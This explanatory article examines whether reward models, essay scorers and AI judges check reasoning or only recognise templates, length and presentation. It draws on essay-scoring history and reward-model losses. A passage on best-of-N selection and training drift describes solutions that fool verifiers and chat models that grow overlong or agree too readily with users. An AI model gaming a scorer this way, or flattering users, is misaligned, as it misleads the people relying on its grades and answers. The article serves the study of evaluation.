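# Testing whether reward models and AI judges check reasoning or recognize familiar answers

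## What these scorers do and four ways they can get a score right

Automatic scoring means grading written answers by computer. It began in the 1960s as a way to relieve teachers of marking essays. Companies that build language models now use it for much of their grading because their models write far more answers than people could read. They use the grades to train models to write more of whatever scored well, and to compare models on benchmarks.

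A scorer is any automatic system that scores answers, and a prompt is the question or task that an answer responds to. Researchers mostly work with essay scorers, reward models and AI judges. A scorer can agree with human marks without checking whether an answer's reasoning is sound, yet people tend to trust a scorer once its scores agree with those marks.

### Three kinds of scorer

Ellis Page built the earliest known essay scorer, Project Essay Grade, in the mid-1960s. Blood, in *Automated Essay Scoring*, describes how he did it. Page collected 276 high-school essays and had at least four expert raters give each one a single overall mark. He then settled on thirty features that a computer could count, such as the number of paragraphs, the number of apostrophes and whether the essay had a title, and fitted a regression:

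$$\text{predicted mark} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{30}x_{30}$$

Each $x$ is one feature of the essay, and the regression sets the weights $b$ to bring the predictions as close as possible to the raters' average mark. Essay length in words received the largest weight, followed by the spread of word lengths. The program's marks correlated with the experts' at .71. Page reported that, on a fresh sample of essays, the program's agreement with the human raters was indistinguishable from their agreement with one another.

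Page's countable features did not measure what an essay claimed. He knew this and called them "proxes", stand-ins for the qualities a rater cares about. Later systems counted subtler things, but Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, noted that developers still fitted them to predict human ratings, so they could inherit the raters' biases. Zhang also noted that these systems could not directly assess an argument or judge whether a claim was true.

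A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to output a number for a prompt and an answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually add a small layer on top of the language model that turns its internal representation of the text into one score. OpenAI trained a reward model for InstructGPT, an early chat-style model, on comparisons drawn from people's rankings of four to nine answers to each prompt.

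An AI judge needs no retraining, though some developers do train one. It is a general language model with grading instructions in its input. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{\text{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the material to grade, $C$ is the context that holds the grading instructions, $\oplus$ joins the two, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the evaluation that the model then writes. The evaluation may be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two answers or a pick from a list. The instructions for MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, are typical. They ask the judge to compare two answers for accuracy, relevance, depth and so on, to ignore length and order of presentation, to explain itself briefly, and to finish with a verdict of A, B or tie. Nothing guarantees that the judge does as it is told, since the instructions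 are simply more text in the input.

### What the training losses ask for

Developers train a reward model by minimizing a loss, a number that grows as the model's scores differ more from the human labels. The form of the loss depends on the type of label.

Most reward models learn from preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with one marked as preferred. The standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then

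$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. The loss is 0.69 when the gap is zero, 0.13 when the gap is 2 in favour of the chosen answer, and 2.13 when it is 2 in favour of the rejected answer.

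Where answers are simply right or wrong, developers can label each one separately. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, give the usual cross-entropy loss, in which $z_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and $r$ is now the predicted probability of correctness:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \big[z_i \log r(x_i,y_i) + (1-z_i)\log(1-r(x_i,y_i))\big]$$

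A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the answer is correct and 2.30 if it is not.

A scorer need not use the prompt $x$, even though both formulas contain it. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a given prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Parts of the score that depend only on the prompt therefore cancel out, but parts that depend only on the answer remain, and a scorer can rely on them entirely if they happen to predict the labels. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly splits the reward into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. A scorer can also lower the cross-entropy loss by learning which questions are easy, but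 this does not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RRM* why ordinary preference data does little to discourage this. Both answers in a pair are normally on topic, so the model rarely sees a good answer to the wrong question, and training does little to make it use the prompt. If the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a model that only counts tokens (the word fragments that language models process) reaches 80% accuracy. They also prove that training cannot always distinguish between possible causes of a preference. If length and real quality rise and fall together perfectly in the training data, any preference based on quality can be rewritten as one based on length, with the same probabilities for every pair, so no amount of such data favours either version. Real data is never that extreme, but even a modest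 correlation can make this a practical worry.

### Scoring the outcome and scoring the steps

Neither loss requires the scorer to check reasoning steps. How much the labels encourage this checking depends on what people label. This question shows why: *A rectangle is 3 metres wide and 6 metres long. What is its area in square metres?* The correct working is 3 × 6 = 18. A confused student might add the four sides instead, 3 + 6 + 3 + 6, and also get 18.

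An outcome reward model learns from one label per answer, which records whether the final result was right. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained an early one, which they called a verifier, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school-level training problems and marked a solution correct if it reached the right final answer, acknowledging that some would do so by flawed reasoning. Under such labels, the student who added up the sides counts as correct, so the model is trained to reward a wrong method for finding areas.

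A process reward model learns from a label on every step. The loss has the same cross-entropy form, summed over the steps $s_1, \dots, s_K$ of a solution:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[y_i \log r(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}) + (1-y_i)\log(1-r(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}))\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if step $i$ is correct, and the scorer sees the prompt and the earlier steps. A person labelling the rectangle solutions would mark "add the four sides" as wrong, regardless of the final answer.

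The names of these scorers can be misleading. Many outcome reward models, including the default version by Cobbe and colleagues, output a probability after every token, but they aren't trained on separate grades for each step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that every token carries the same label, copied from the final result. Developers can also produce step labels without anyone reading the steps, by having a model continue several times from the middle of a solution and counting how often it finishes correctly. A high label then shows only that the model can still reach the correct answer from that point, even if the step is invalid. Even with careful human step labels, a scorer may learn what valid steps usually look like rather than how to check them.

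### Four routes to the same score

Suppose a scorer gives full marks to the answer "3 × 6 = 18". The score is right, and the scorer could have reached it in at least four ways.

The scorer could have checked the steps against the question. The question asks for an area, an area is width times length, the sides are 3 and 6, and their product is 18. A scorer that works this way marks down the student who added up the sides.

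The scorer could have matched an answer template, meaning a pattern of words, structure or result that earned high scores on this prompt in training. After a few hundred marked answers to the rectangle question, "3 × 6" and "18 square metres" predict full marks well enough for the scorer to rely on them alone. Some essay scorers are designed to do a version of this. For example, e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service, compares an essay's vocabulary with that of top-scoring essays on the same prompt. A template can also penalize good work. A child who divides the rectangle into unit squares and counts eighteen has a sound method, but may lose marks because few others used it.

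A scorer could also reward features that look good on any prompt, such as a clean equation, a stated unit, numbered steps, a confident tone, or length. Project Essay Grade worked in roughly this way. Cobbe and colleagues similarly suspected that their verifiers often relied on coarse heuristics rather than a thorough check, because verification stayed remarkably effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the model writing the solutions. They inferred this from model size and did not test it directly.

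The scorer could also have recalled the known result. The language model behind an AI judge was trained on a great deal of text, in which textbook problems often appear with their solutions. A judge that has memorized 18 as the answer needs to check only the last number, so it passes both the child who counted squares and the student who added up the sides. Unlike template matching, recall doesn't require marked answers to the prompt or depend on how an answer is worded.

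All four routes can give "3 × 6 = 18" full marks on the familiar rectangle, but their scores differ on new prompts. The table shows this for a rectangle that is now 4 metres wide, so the correct area is 24, and for an unrelated question that was not in the scorer's training data.

| Route | Rectangle of 4 by 6 metres | Unrelated new question |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the steps | Accepts 24 and rejects 18 | Accuracy holds, unless the mathematics is too hard for the scorer |
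| Matching an answer template | Favours 18, which used to earn full marks | Accuracy falls towards chance, because there is no template to match |
| Rewarding generally attractive features | Favours the better-presented answer, whether it ends in 24 or 18 | Accuracy holds to the extent that well-presented answers tend to be correct |
| Recalling the known result | Accepts 24 if it knows that result, but may favour 18 if it mistakes the question for the old one | Accuracy holds on problems with published solutions and falls on others |

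Of the four ways, only template matching predicts a general collapse on unrelated questions. A scorer that does well on them may be checking the reasoning, but it may also be rewarding presentation, or the underlying language model may have already seen the questions even though they weren't in the reward model's training pairs. A scorer that does poorly may also be checking, since it can still fail when the problems are too hard for it. A scorer could plausibly combine methods too, recalling the famous problems, checking the easy ones and judging the rest by presentation.

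### Why agreement with human marks cannot separate them

The usual measure of an essay scorer is quadratic weighted kappa. It compares two lists of marks, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. For marks from 1 to $\ell$,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(\ell-1)^2}$$

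$O_{ij}$ counts the essays to which one rater gave $i$ and the other gave $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the count to expect if the two raters kept their overall habits but marked independently. Identical marks give a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, showed that the formula reduces to one that needs no tables. For human marks $a$ and scorer marks $b$ on $n$ essays,

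$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (a_k-b_k)^2}{\sum_k a_k^2+\sum_k b_k^2-\frac{2}{n}\left(\sum_k a_k\right)\left(\sum_k b_k\right)}$$

Suppose a person marks three essays 1, 2 and 3, and a scorer marks them 2, 1 and 3. The squared differences add up to 2, and quadratic weighted kappa is 1 minus that sum divided by 14 + 14 − 24 = 4, which gives 0.50. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena use this example in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* to show how sensitive the measure is. If both give the last essay a 4 instead of a 3, they agree and disagree as often as before, but kappa rises to between 0.78 and 0.79, above the 0.70 that is a common threshold for accepting an essay scorer. In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) found other unstable or misleading results that depended on the size of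 the dataset, the balance of marks and the range of the scale. They also noted that kappa has remained the field's standard for over two decades.

A better statistic of the same kind would not show which of the four routes a scorer used. Kappa only compares two lists of marks, as does accuracy on preference pairs, which is the share of pairs where the better answer gets the higher reward. Suppose there are 100 answers to the original rectangle question, half of them a tidy "3 × 6 = 18" and half an untidy attempt that ends in some other number. Scorers using each of the four routes could mark all 100 correctly and get a kappa of 1. Telling them apart would require adding unusual cases, such as the summed sides or an untidy correct answer, and a random sample of familiar answers may contain hardly any.

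There is evidence that this happens outside toy examples. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to list their reasons and counted how many of the human experts' reasons each list included. One prompt asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the answer that the experts preferred. The list from o3 matched three of the experts' four reasons and pointed out that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name. The list from o3-mini matched none of the four. It cited the emojis as a strength and credited the winning answer for stating that it was under 100 characters, without establishing that it was. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini recovered the experts' reasons only about half as well.

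The measure is limited because the reasons a judge writes down may not be the ones that produced its verdict. Human graders can also give similar scores but different reasons. Blood describes a 2001 study by Shi in which native and non-native English speakers gave similar marks to essays by Chinese university students. The native speakers' explanations focused on content and language, while the non-native speakers' focused on organization and length.

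### What changes when scores select answers

A scorer that is right for poor reasons may do little harm while it grades answers like those it was tested on, but developers use scores to choose answers. The simplest method, best-of-N, samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one the scorer rates highest. Cobbe and colleagues used N = 100 for most of their tests and gained about as much as they would have from making the language model thirty times bigger. With their smaller model, results improved up to about 400 samples and then began to decline. They attributed the decline to wider searches eventually finding wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

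The four routes help explain that decline. Each extra sample is another chance to find a correct solution, which helps a scorer that checks the work. But it is also another chance to draw a wrong solution that is very well presented, and a scorer that rewards presentation tends to rank such solutions at the top.

Training against a reward model repeats this selection many thousands of times and changes the model that writes the answers, so the answers drift away from those on which anyone measured agreement. Developers usually slow this drift by adding a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) list habits of current chat models that look like the result of this drift: answers that are too long, agree too readily with the user or have too much formatting. They say the cause of these habits is still unclear,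 and that one possible cause is a reward model fitted too closely to its training data.

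## Choosing between one scorer per prompt and one for all prompts

Developers can fit a separate essay scorer to the marked essays on each prompt, or a single scorer to essays on many prompts. A prompt-specific scorer may come to rely on an answer template. A generic scorer uses the same features and weights on every prompt, so it has no answer template for a new prompt, but it can still reward length. A large comparison in 2010 found that the two kinds of scorer agreed with human raters almost equally well on most tasks. We can't interpret that result as evidence about reasoning without knowing what the raters were rewarding.

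### From Project Essay Grade to e-rater

Project Essay Grade used nothing from the prompt. It relied on features such as the number of commas and the length of words, which a computer could measure in an essay on any subject. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) compared the program with human raters. After fitting the weights to 138 essays, Page had the program and four human judges mark 138 essays by other students. In a table headed "Which One is the Computer?", he reported that the correlations between any two of the five ranged from .44 to .61.

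He acknowledged that this covered little of an essay. His programs largely ignored word order. He had started by imitating raters' judgments of style because he expected that to bring the quickest results, and he treated content as a separate problem. For content, he sketched a future program that would break an essay into elementary statements, allow for synonyms, and compare the result with a "master essay". Such a program would have needed a new master essay for each subject and language-processing routines that nobody had yet perfected.

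Page then put the project aside. He told Education Week (1995) that the technology of the time was not ready because there were no personal computers and students usually wrote essays by hand. He released a new version in the 1990s, when computers were common in schools and large tests were adding essays. By then he had competitors, most of whom fitted a new scorer to each prompt.

The first version of e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) began using in 1999, had a separate scoring model for each prompt. *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Ben-Simon and Bennett, 2007) explains that the program computed about sixty linguistic features for each essay. For each prompt, a stepwise regression then selected the features, usually eight to twelve, that best predicted the raters' marks. The features and their weights could differ between prompts, so a student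 who wrote in the same way on two prompts might get two different marks, even though the human raters used the same grading instructions for both. A feature could even raise the mark on one prompt and lower it on another. According to *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006), this was common in practice because the features overlapped heavily and each was only weakly related to the marks.

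The Intelligent Essay Assessor, developed at the University of Colorado in the late 1990s, emphasized content. It used latent semantic analysis, a method from information retrieval. The program counts which words occur together in relevant texts, such as textbooks, and compresses the counts into a "semantic space" where words with similar uses lie close together. It then places each essay in that space, scores its content based on the grades of nearby essays that have already been marked, and adds measures of style and mechanics. This is still a template, because it compares each essay with what earlier writers said, but it is more forgiving than a list of words because two essays can count as similar without sharing many words.

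ETS moved toward one scorer for all prompts with the second version of e-rater, introduced in 2003. Attali and Burstein describe it as having only ten features, the same for every prompt. Eight concerned form: grammar, usage, mechanics, style, organization, development, vocabulary level and word length. The other two depended on the prompt, and developers could leave them out. With one scorer for all prompts, ETS could introduce a new prompt without first collecting and marking hundreds of essays on it. Attali and Burstein also argued that this was fairer, because if all the prompts in a test share one set of grading instructions, a given quality of organization should count the same on each.

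In a test on more than 25,000 essays written for 64 prompts, from sixth-grade schoolwork to the business school admissions test, generic scorers agreed with human raters about as well as prompt-specific ones did. But the researchers did not consider such agreement enough, because a scorer that looked only at essay length could agree with human raters almost as often as the raters agreed with one another.

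### How a vocabulary feature becomes an answer template

The two prompt-specific features in e-rater are the clearest case of a learned template, because every step is open to inspection. The developer first sorts the marked essays on one prompt by score, from 1 to 6, and removes some common function words. Each remaining word $i$ then gets a weight for each score $s$:

$$W_{is} = \frac{F_{is}}{\text{MaxF}_s}\,\log\frac{N}{N_i}$$

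$F_{is}$ is how often the word occurs in essays with that score, and $\text{MaxF}_s$ is the count for the most frequent word in those essays. $N$ is the number of marked essays, and $N_i$ is the number that contain the word. A word has a large weight if it occurs often in essays with that score and appears in few essays overall. A word that occurs in every essay has a weight of zero.

The program weights the words of a new essay in the same way, using the essay's own counts in the first fraction:

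$$W_i = \frac{F_i}{\text{MaxF}}\,\log\frac{N}{N_i}$$

It then measures how closely the essay's weights match those of each score group, using the cosine:

$$\cos(\text{essay}, s) = \frac{\sum_i W_i W_{is}}{\sqrt{\sum_i W_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i W_{is}^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the essay and the group use the weighted words in the same proportions, and 0 means that they share none of them. Comparing the essay with each score group gives six cosines. One feature is the score group with the highest cosine, and the other is the cosine with the highest-scoring group.

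Take a prompt that Attali and Burstein give as typical, on whether schools should lengthen the school year at the expense of vacations. Suppose there are 200 marked essays and, to keep the sums short, only three words that count. The essays marked 6 use "vacation" 60 times, "retention" 15 times and "fun" 6 times. The essays marked 2 use them 60, 0 and 30 times. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

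| Word | Essays containing it | Weight in essays marked 6 | Weight in essays marked 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vacation | 160 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| retention | 20 | 0.58 | 0 |
| fun | 50 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

A new essay that uses "vacation" four times and "retention" twice has a cosine of 0.96 with the essays marked 6 and 0.06 with those marked 2. Another student argues that children forget their lessons over the summer, and uses "vacation" four times and "fun" once. This second essay may make the same point as the first in plainer words, but its cosine is 0.38 with the essays marked 6 and 0.97 with those marked 2. The first essay's cosines would be the same if the student had claimed, with the same word counts, that long vacations improve retention.

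Almost 2,000 of the school students in Attali and Burstein's data had written on two prompts, which gave some evidence of how closely these features were tied to the prompt. Across a student's two essays, most features correlated in the mid .40s, but the two vocabulary features correlated below .20 and below .10. A student whose words resembled those of the best essays on one prompt was hardly more likely than other students to do the same on the other. The vocabulary features may have measured fit to the existing answers rather than a lasting skill, but the low correlations could also be noise, since there were only about 200 essays per prompt.

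### The 2010 comparison

*Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) separated two possible advantages of a prompt-specific scorer, weights fitted to the prompt and information about the prompt's vocabulary. The study used three writing tasks, two from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, and one from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. In the GRE argument task, the writer criticizes the reasoning in a short passage. In the GRE issue task and the TOEFL independent task, the writer gives an opinion on a general topic.

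There were 139 argument prompts, 113 issue prompts and 26 TOEFL prompts. Attali and colleagues drew up to 3,000 essays for each GRE prompt, and had 205,566 TOEFL test records. They compared three scorers:

- a generic scorer with the eight features of form
- a prompt-specific scorer with the same eight features, but with weights fitted to essays on the prompt in question
- a prompt-specific scorer with the two vocabulary features added

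They tested the generic scorer on prompts left out of its training. To mark essays on one argument prompt, for example, they fitted the weights to essays on the other 138. All three scorers marked essays that were not used to fit them. The table gives the average quadratic weighted kappa between each set of scores and the first human rater's marks.

| Writing task | Second human rater | Generic | Prompt-specific | Prompt-specific with vocabulary |
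|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE argument | .78 | .72 | .73 | .76 |
| GRE issue | .74 | .76 | .76 | .77 |
| TOEFL independent | .70 | .72 | .73 | .73 |

Fitting the weights to the prompt made almost no difference on any task. Vocabulary made a visible difference only on the argument task, where it added .03. This makes sense because everyone who criticizes the same flawed passage has the same flaws to find, and the best essays tend to name them. On the two opinion tasks, the generic scorer's scores agreed with the first rater's slightly better than the second rater's did, even though the scorer had not been trained on any essays on the prompt.

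The weights in the prompt-specific scorer with vocabulary follow the same pattern. Here they are as percentages of the total, averaged over prompts:

| Features | GRE argument | GRE issue | TOEFL independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 34 | 30 | 31 |
| Development | 26 | 28 | 28 |
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 14 | 22 | 25 |
| Vocabulary level and word length | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Prompt-specific vocabulary | 20 | 11 | 6 |

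The "organization" and "development" features measure less than their names suggest. Organization depends on how many parts the program detects in an essay, such as an introduction, main points and a conclusion. Development depends on the average number of words in each part. Multiplying the number of parts by the average words per part gives roughly the essay's length, so close to 60% of the weight went to two features that together roughly measure length.

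The generic scorer matched the raters' average mark on each prompt less closely than the prompt-specific scorers did. Its average was off by .10 standard deviations on argument prompts, .05 on issue prompts and .07 on TOEFL prompts, compared with .01 to .03 for the prompt-specific scorers. Inconsistent marking by the raters may explain some of this difference. Essay marks aren't adjusted to be comparable across prompts, so raters could be harsher on some prompts than on others, and a scorer fitted to each prompt would reproduce those differences. Attali and colleagues checked this against GRE verbal scores, which ETS keeps comparable across test dates. For each argument prompt, they estimated the verbal score that corresponded to an average essay mark. If the marking standard is constant, that verbal score should be the same on every prompt. The generic scores came as close to a constant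 standard as the human marks did.

The generic score on a person's argument essay also had a correlation of .69 with the score on the same person's issue essay, compared with .62 for the second human rater's mark. The generic scorer was therefore measuring something stable about the writers, which could equally be fluency or sound reasoning.

### The evaluations of 2012 and what ETS adopted

Averages over 139 prompts can hide bad results on some of them. *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) tested e-rater against fixed limits, using more than 750,000 essays on the same 252 GRE prompts. It also tested a compromise, in which a generic scorer had a constant added for each prompt to make its average score match the raters'.

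*The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) reports results for each prompt. ETS wanted a scorer's correlation and kappa with human marks both to be at least .70. On the issue task, every kind of scorer met that standard on every prompt. On the argument task, the generic scorer missed it on 13 prompts and the compromise still missed it on 11, so the failures were probably due mainly to missing vocabulary rather than a wrong average. ETS also wanted a scorer's average to be within .15 standard deviations of the raters' average. The generic scorer exceeded that on 4 issue prompts and on 37 argument prompts, more than a quarter of the argument prompts, although its average over all of them was only .02 off.

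Ramineni and colleagues therefore recommended the compromise for the issue task and prompt-specific scorers for the argument task. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, ETS instead used generic scorers for both tasks in the revised GRE because they were easier to install and maintain. *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Breyer, Attali and colleagues, 2014) supported that choice after comparing eight versions of e-rater for each task and checking them on data from people who took the test in spring 2012.

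The choice had lower stakes because ETS did not use e-rater to set GRE marks, only to check a single human rater. If the two differed by more than half a point, another person read the essay, and only the human marks counted. ETS had chosen this cautious arrangement after finding large differences between e-rater's scores and human marks for some groups of test takers. E-rater scored issue essays from China up to .60 standard deviations above the human marks, and argument essays by African American test takers up to .18 below. A follow-up study that Wendler and Bridgeman summarize suggested that e-rater penalized language errors too lightly, tended to overvalue long essays and occasionally undervalued content.

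They also describe a trial of new GRE prompts that paired the same passage with different questions. One person might have to discuss the unstated assumptions of an argument, and another the evidence needed to evaluate it. ETS hoped this would discourage memorized, all-purpose essays. It fitted one generic scorer to each task, with no adjustment for which question a writer had received, and tried them on 17,356 essays. The correlation between e-rater and a human rater was .74 on argument essays, the same as between two humans, and .82 on issue essays, compared with .77 between two humans. But the writers were presumably trying to answer the question they were given, so these figures don't show how e-rater would have scored a good essay on the wrong question.

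### Did content matter to the raters?

Attali and colleagues concluded from their 2010 results that content "does not have an important role in human scoring" of such essays. The results show that word overlap adds little to predicting human marks on opinion tasks, but they are weaker evidence about how much raters care about content.

The two content features record which words an essay uses, so they can't distinguish a sound argument from an unsound one in the same vocabulary. A rater might therefore care a great deal about the argument even if these features don't help predict that rater's scores. And if people who argue well also tend to write long, orderly essays, the form features can predict scores that were based on content, just as length can be a proxy for quality in preference data.

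A feature's weight is a poor guide to its importance, because weight can shift between overlapping features. Ben-Simon and Bennett used a version of e-rater that counted essay length as a separate feature. That version gave organization and development together only 9% to 14% of the weight, compared with about 60% in the 2010 study. The writers and prompts also differed, so the gap doesn't show that one group of raters cared several times as much about organization as the other.

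To compare such weights with the views of people who teach and study writing, Ben-Simon and Bennett asked two committees of five, drawn from teachers, state education staff and academics, how much various qualities should count in essays by American eighth-graders. Before seeing how e-rater measured these qualities, the committees gave 63% to 71% of the total weight to organization, development and the treatment of the topic. The version of e-rater fitted to human marks gave those qualities 20% or 21%. It gave 69% to 73% to correct language and essay length, for which the committees wanted 20% to 26%. The developers caused part of that gap by fixing the weight of length at 30% by hand. But the regression gave correct language alone about 40%, while the committees gave it at most 16%.

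To explain this, Ben-Simon and Bennett suggested that raters may rely on errors of grammar and spelling, whatever the grading instructions emphasize. Testing companies want raters to work fast and agree with one another, and these errors are quick to spot and hard to dispute. If so, a generic scorer that counts errors and words would agree with the raters because both reward form, and it would keep agreeing on new prompts. When the researchers applied their own scorers to four new prompts, updating only the vocabulary features with 100 essays on each, agreement with raters barely fell. They wrote that this stability might mean only that raters attend to the same features on every prompt.

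Attali and colleagues cited the committees' views as evidence that raters are mistaken about what drives their marks. But the committees were experts describing how they thought essays should be marked, not the raters, and they felt that the official grading instructions paid too little attention to content. A 1988 study by Huot gave Attali and colleagues better support. Huot recorded raters thinking aloud and found that most of their comments were about content and organization. This does not settle what produced the marks, since raters can talk about content and still be swayed by length.

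Direct evidence also shows that human raters noticed things e-rater missed. For each of two prompts, Ben-Simon and Bennett gave each committee the 60 essays on which a human rater and e-rater had disagreed most, usually by two points or more. The experts saw both scores without knowing which was which, then settled on their own mark. Their marks correlated at .71 to .86 with the human rater's and .28 to .58 with e-rater's, even though the same committee had chosen the weights for this version of e-rater. About 70% or more of the reasons they gave concerned content and organization. Some comments were about essays that merely restated the prompt, which e-rater had scored higher than the human rater had. Because the researchers picked essays with large disagreements, the results can't show how often raters notice what e-rater misses, but they do show that raters were responding to more than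 form in at least some of the cases where it affected the score.

### Short answers, where the words are most of the mark

The case for prompt-specific scoring is much stronger for science test questions, which often have fixed content to check, than for opinion essays, which do not. Higgins, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words*, studied ten questions in science, biology and English from a public competition held in 2012. Most of the questions were for tenth-graders, and the average answer length ranged from 23 to 59 words, depending on the question. Raters marked the answers for content rather than writing quality. Developers had about 1,300 to 1,800 marked answers per question for training.

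Higgins and colleagues fitted separate scorers to each question. A scorer that used only words, word stems and short strings of letters reached an average quadratic weighted kappa of .745 with human marks. Adding everything else they tried, including length, grammatical errors and the grammatical relations between words, raised the average to .758. The winner of the competition wrote patterns by hand to catch the key ideas in each question and finished less than .01 ahead of the runner-up, who relied on words alone.

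These scorers had learned what the right answer to each question usually looks like, which was nearly enough to score some questions well. They did best on two biology questions that asked students to list concepts or processes. They fell further behind human raters on two English questions that asked students to draw a conclusion from a passage and support it with examples. An answer to that kind of question can contain the expected words and still fail to connect them.

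Higgins and colleagues thought the grammatical features were worth including despite the small gain, because grammar captures some of what a list of words misses. Another question they cite, from a British science test, asks why some wildflowers have a strong scent and bright petals, and the expected answer is "to attract insects". A scorer that only counts words would give the same mark to a student who wrote that insects attract petals. Few students write that when they are trying to answer the question, so the fault barely lowers the kappa. The researchers were concerned about what happens once students and teachers know how the scorer works and find that learning the vocabulary is enough.

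## Testing on prompts the scorer has never seen

A scorer that has learned which words earn marks on one question can't rely on those words for a different one. Developers can therefore look for answer templates with a cross-prompt test, in which they train a scorer on answers to some prompts and test it on answers to others, while keeping the grading instructions the same. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) treats a change of grading instructions as a separate problem. Attali and colleagues tested their generic scorer this way in 2010 and found almost no loss in performance, but neural-network essay scorers later did much worse on new prompts than on familiar ones. The evidence on reward models is less direct.

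### Splitting the data by prompt

The test has four steps:

1. Group all the answers or preference pairs by prompt.
2. Find prompts that are nearly the same and merge their groups.
3. Set aside whole groups for testing, so that the training data contains no answers to the test prompts.
4. Set aside some answers to the training prompts as well, and compare the scorer's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the new prompts.

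Holding out a random fifth of the pairs hides template learning, although it is easier than holding out whole prompts. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 preference pairs, 20 for each of 100 prompts. After a random split, a typical prompt has 16 pairs in training and 4 in the test, and the chance that a given prompt has no pairs in training is less than one in a trillion. Suppose also that a scorer has memorized a template for each training prompt, which lets it pick the better answer 85% of the time, and that it guesses on all other prompts. It would get 85% on the random split and 50% on new prompts.

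Leakage is worse when the pairs come from rankings. People ranked up to nine answers per prompt for InstructGPT, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, with each answer in eight of them. Splitting those pairs at random puts the same answers, not just the same prompts, in both the training and test sets. If a dataset has only one pair per prompt, a random split already separates the prompts, and only near-duplicates can leak.

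Developers have to decide what counts as a near-duplicate. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on language models, gives settings for a similar job, keeping benchmark questions out of training data. The developers looked for shared runs of 8 and 13 words and compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. If the overlap in word runs reached 0.5 or the embedding similarity reached 0.75, an AI judge decided whether the match mattered. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) puts more weight on avoiding false alarms, because long writing prompts often share stock academic phrases. Unless two prompts were identical, they had to share both wording and something specific, such as a title, a name or a source document, to count as a match. This rule removed 27 of 12,999 training prompts.

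A search for templates needs a broader definition of a duplicate. Questions about the area of a 3 by 6 metre rectangle and a 4 by 6 metre rectangle share no title or name, but "multiply the sides and write square metres" fits both. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test, a scorer can do well by using the template. A developer can find out how widely a template works by testing the scorer in stages, first on new answers to old questions, then on old questions with new numbers, then on new questions on the same subject, and finally on new subjects.

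### Essay scorers on the ASAP prompts

Much of the evidence comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) dataset, a public collection of essays by students in grades 7 to 10. It has eight prompts, each with 723 to 1,805 essays. Two prompts ask for an argument, four for a response to a source text and two for a story.

In *Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer*, Ridley, He and colleagues (2020) trained scorers on seven of the prompts and tested them on the eighth, repeating this until they had tested on every prompt. Two of the scorers were neural networks that other researchers had designed for prompt-specific scoring. Networks of this kind had matched human raters on familiar prompts, but on new prompts these two reached average quadratic weighted kappas of only .29 and .44.

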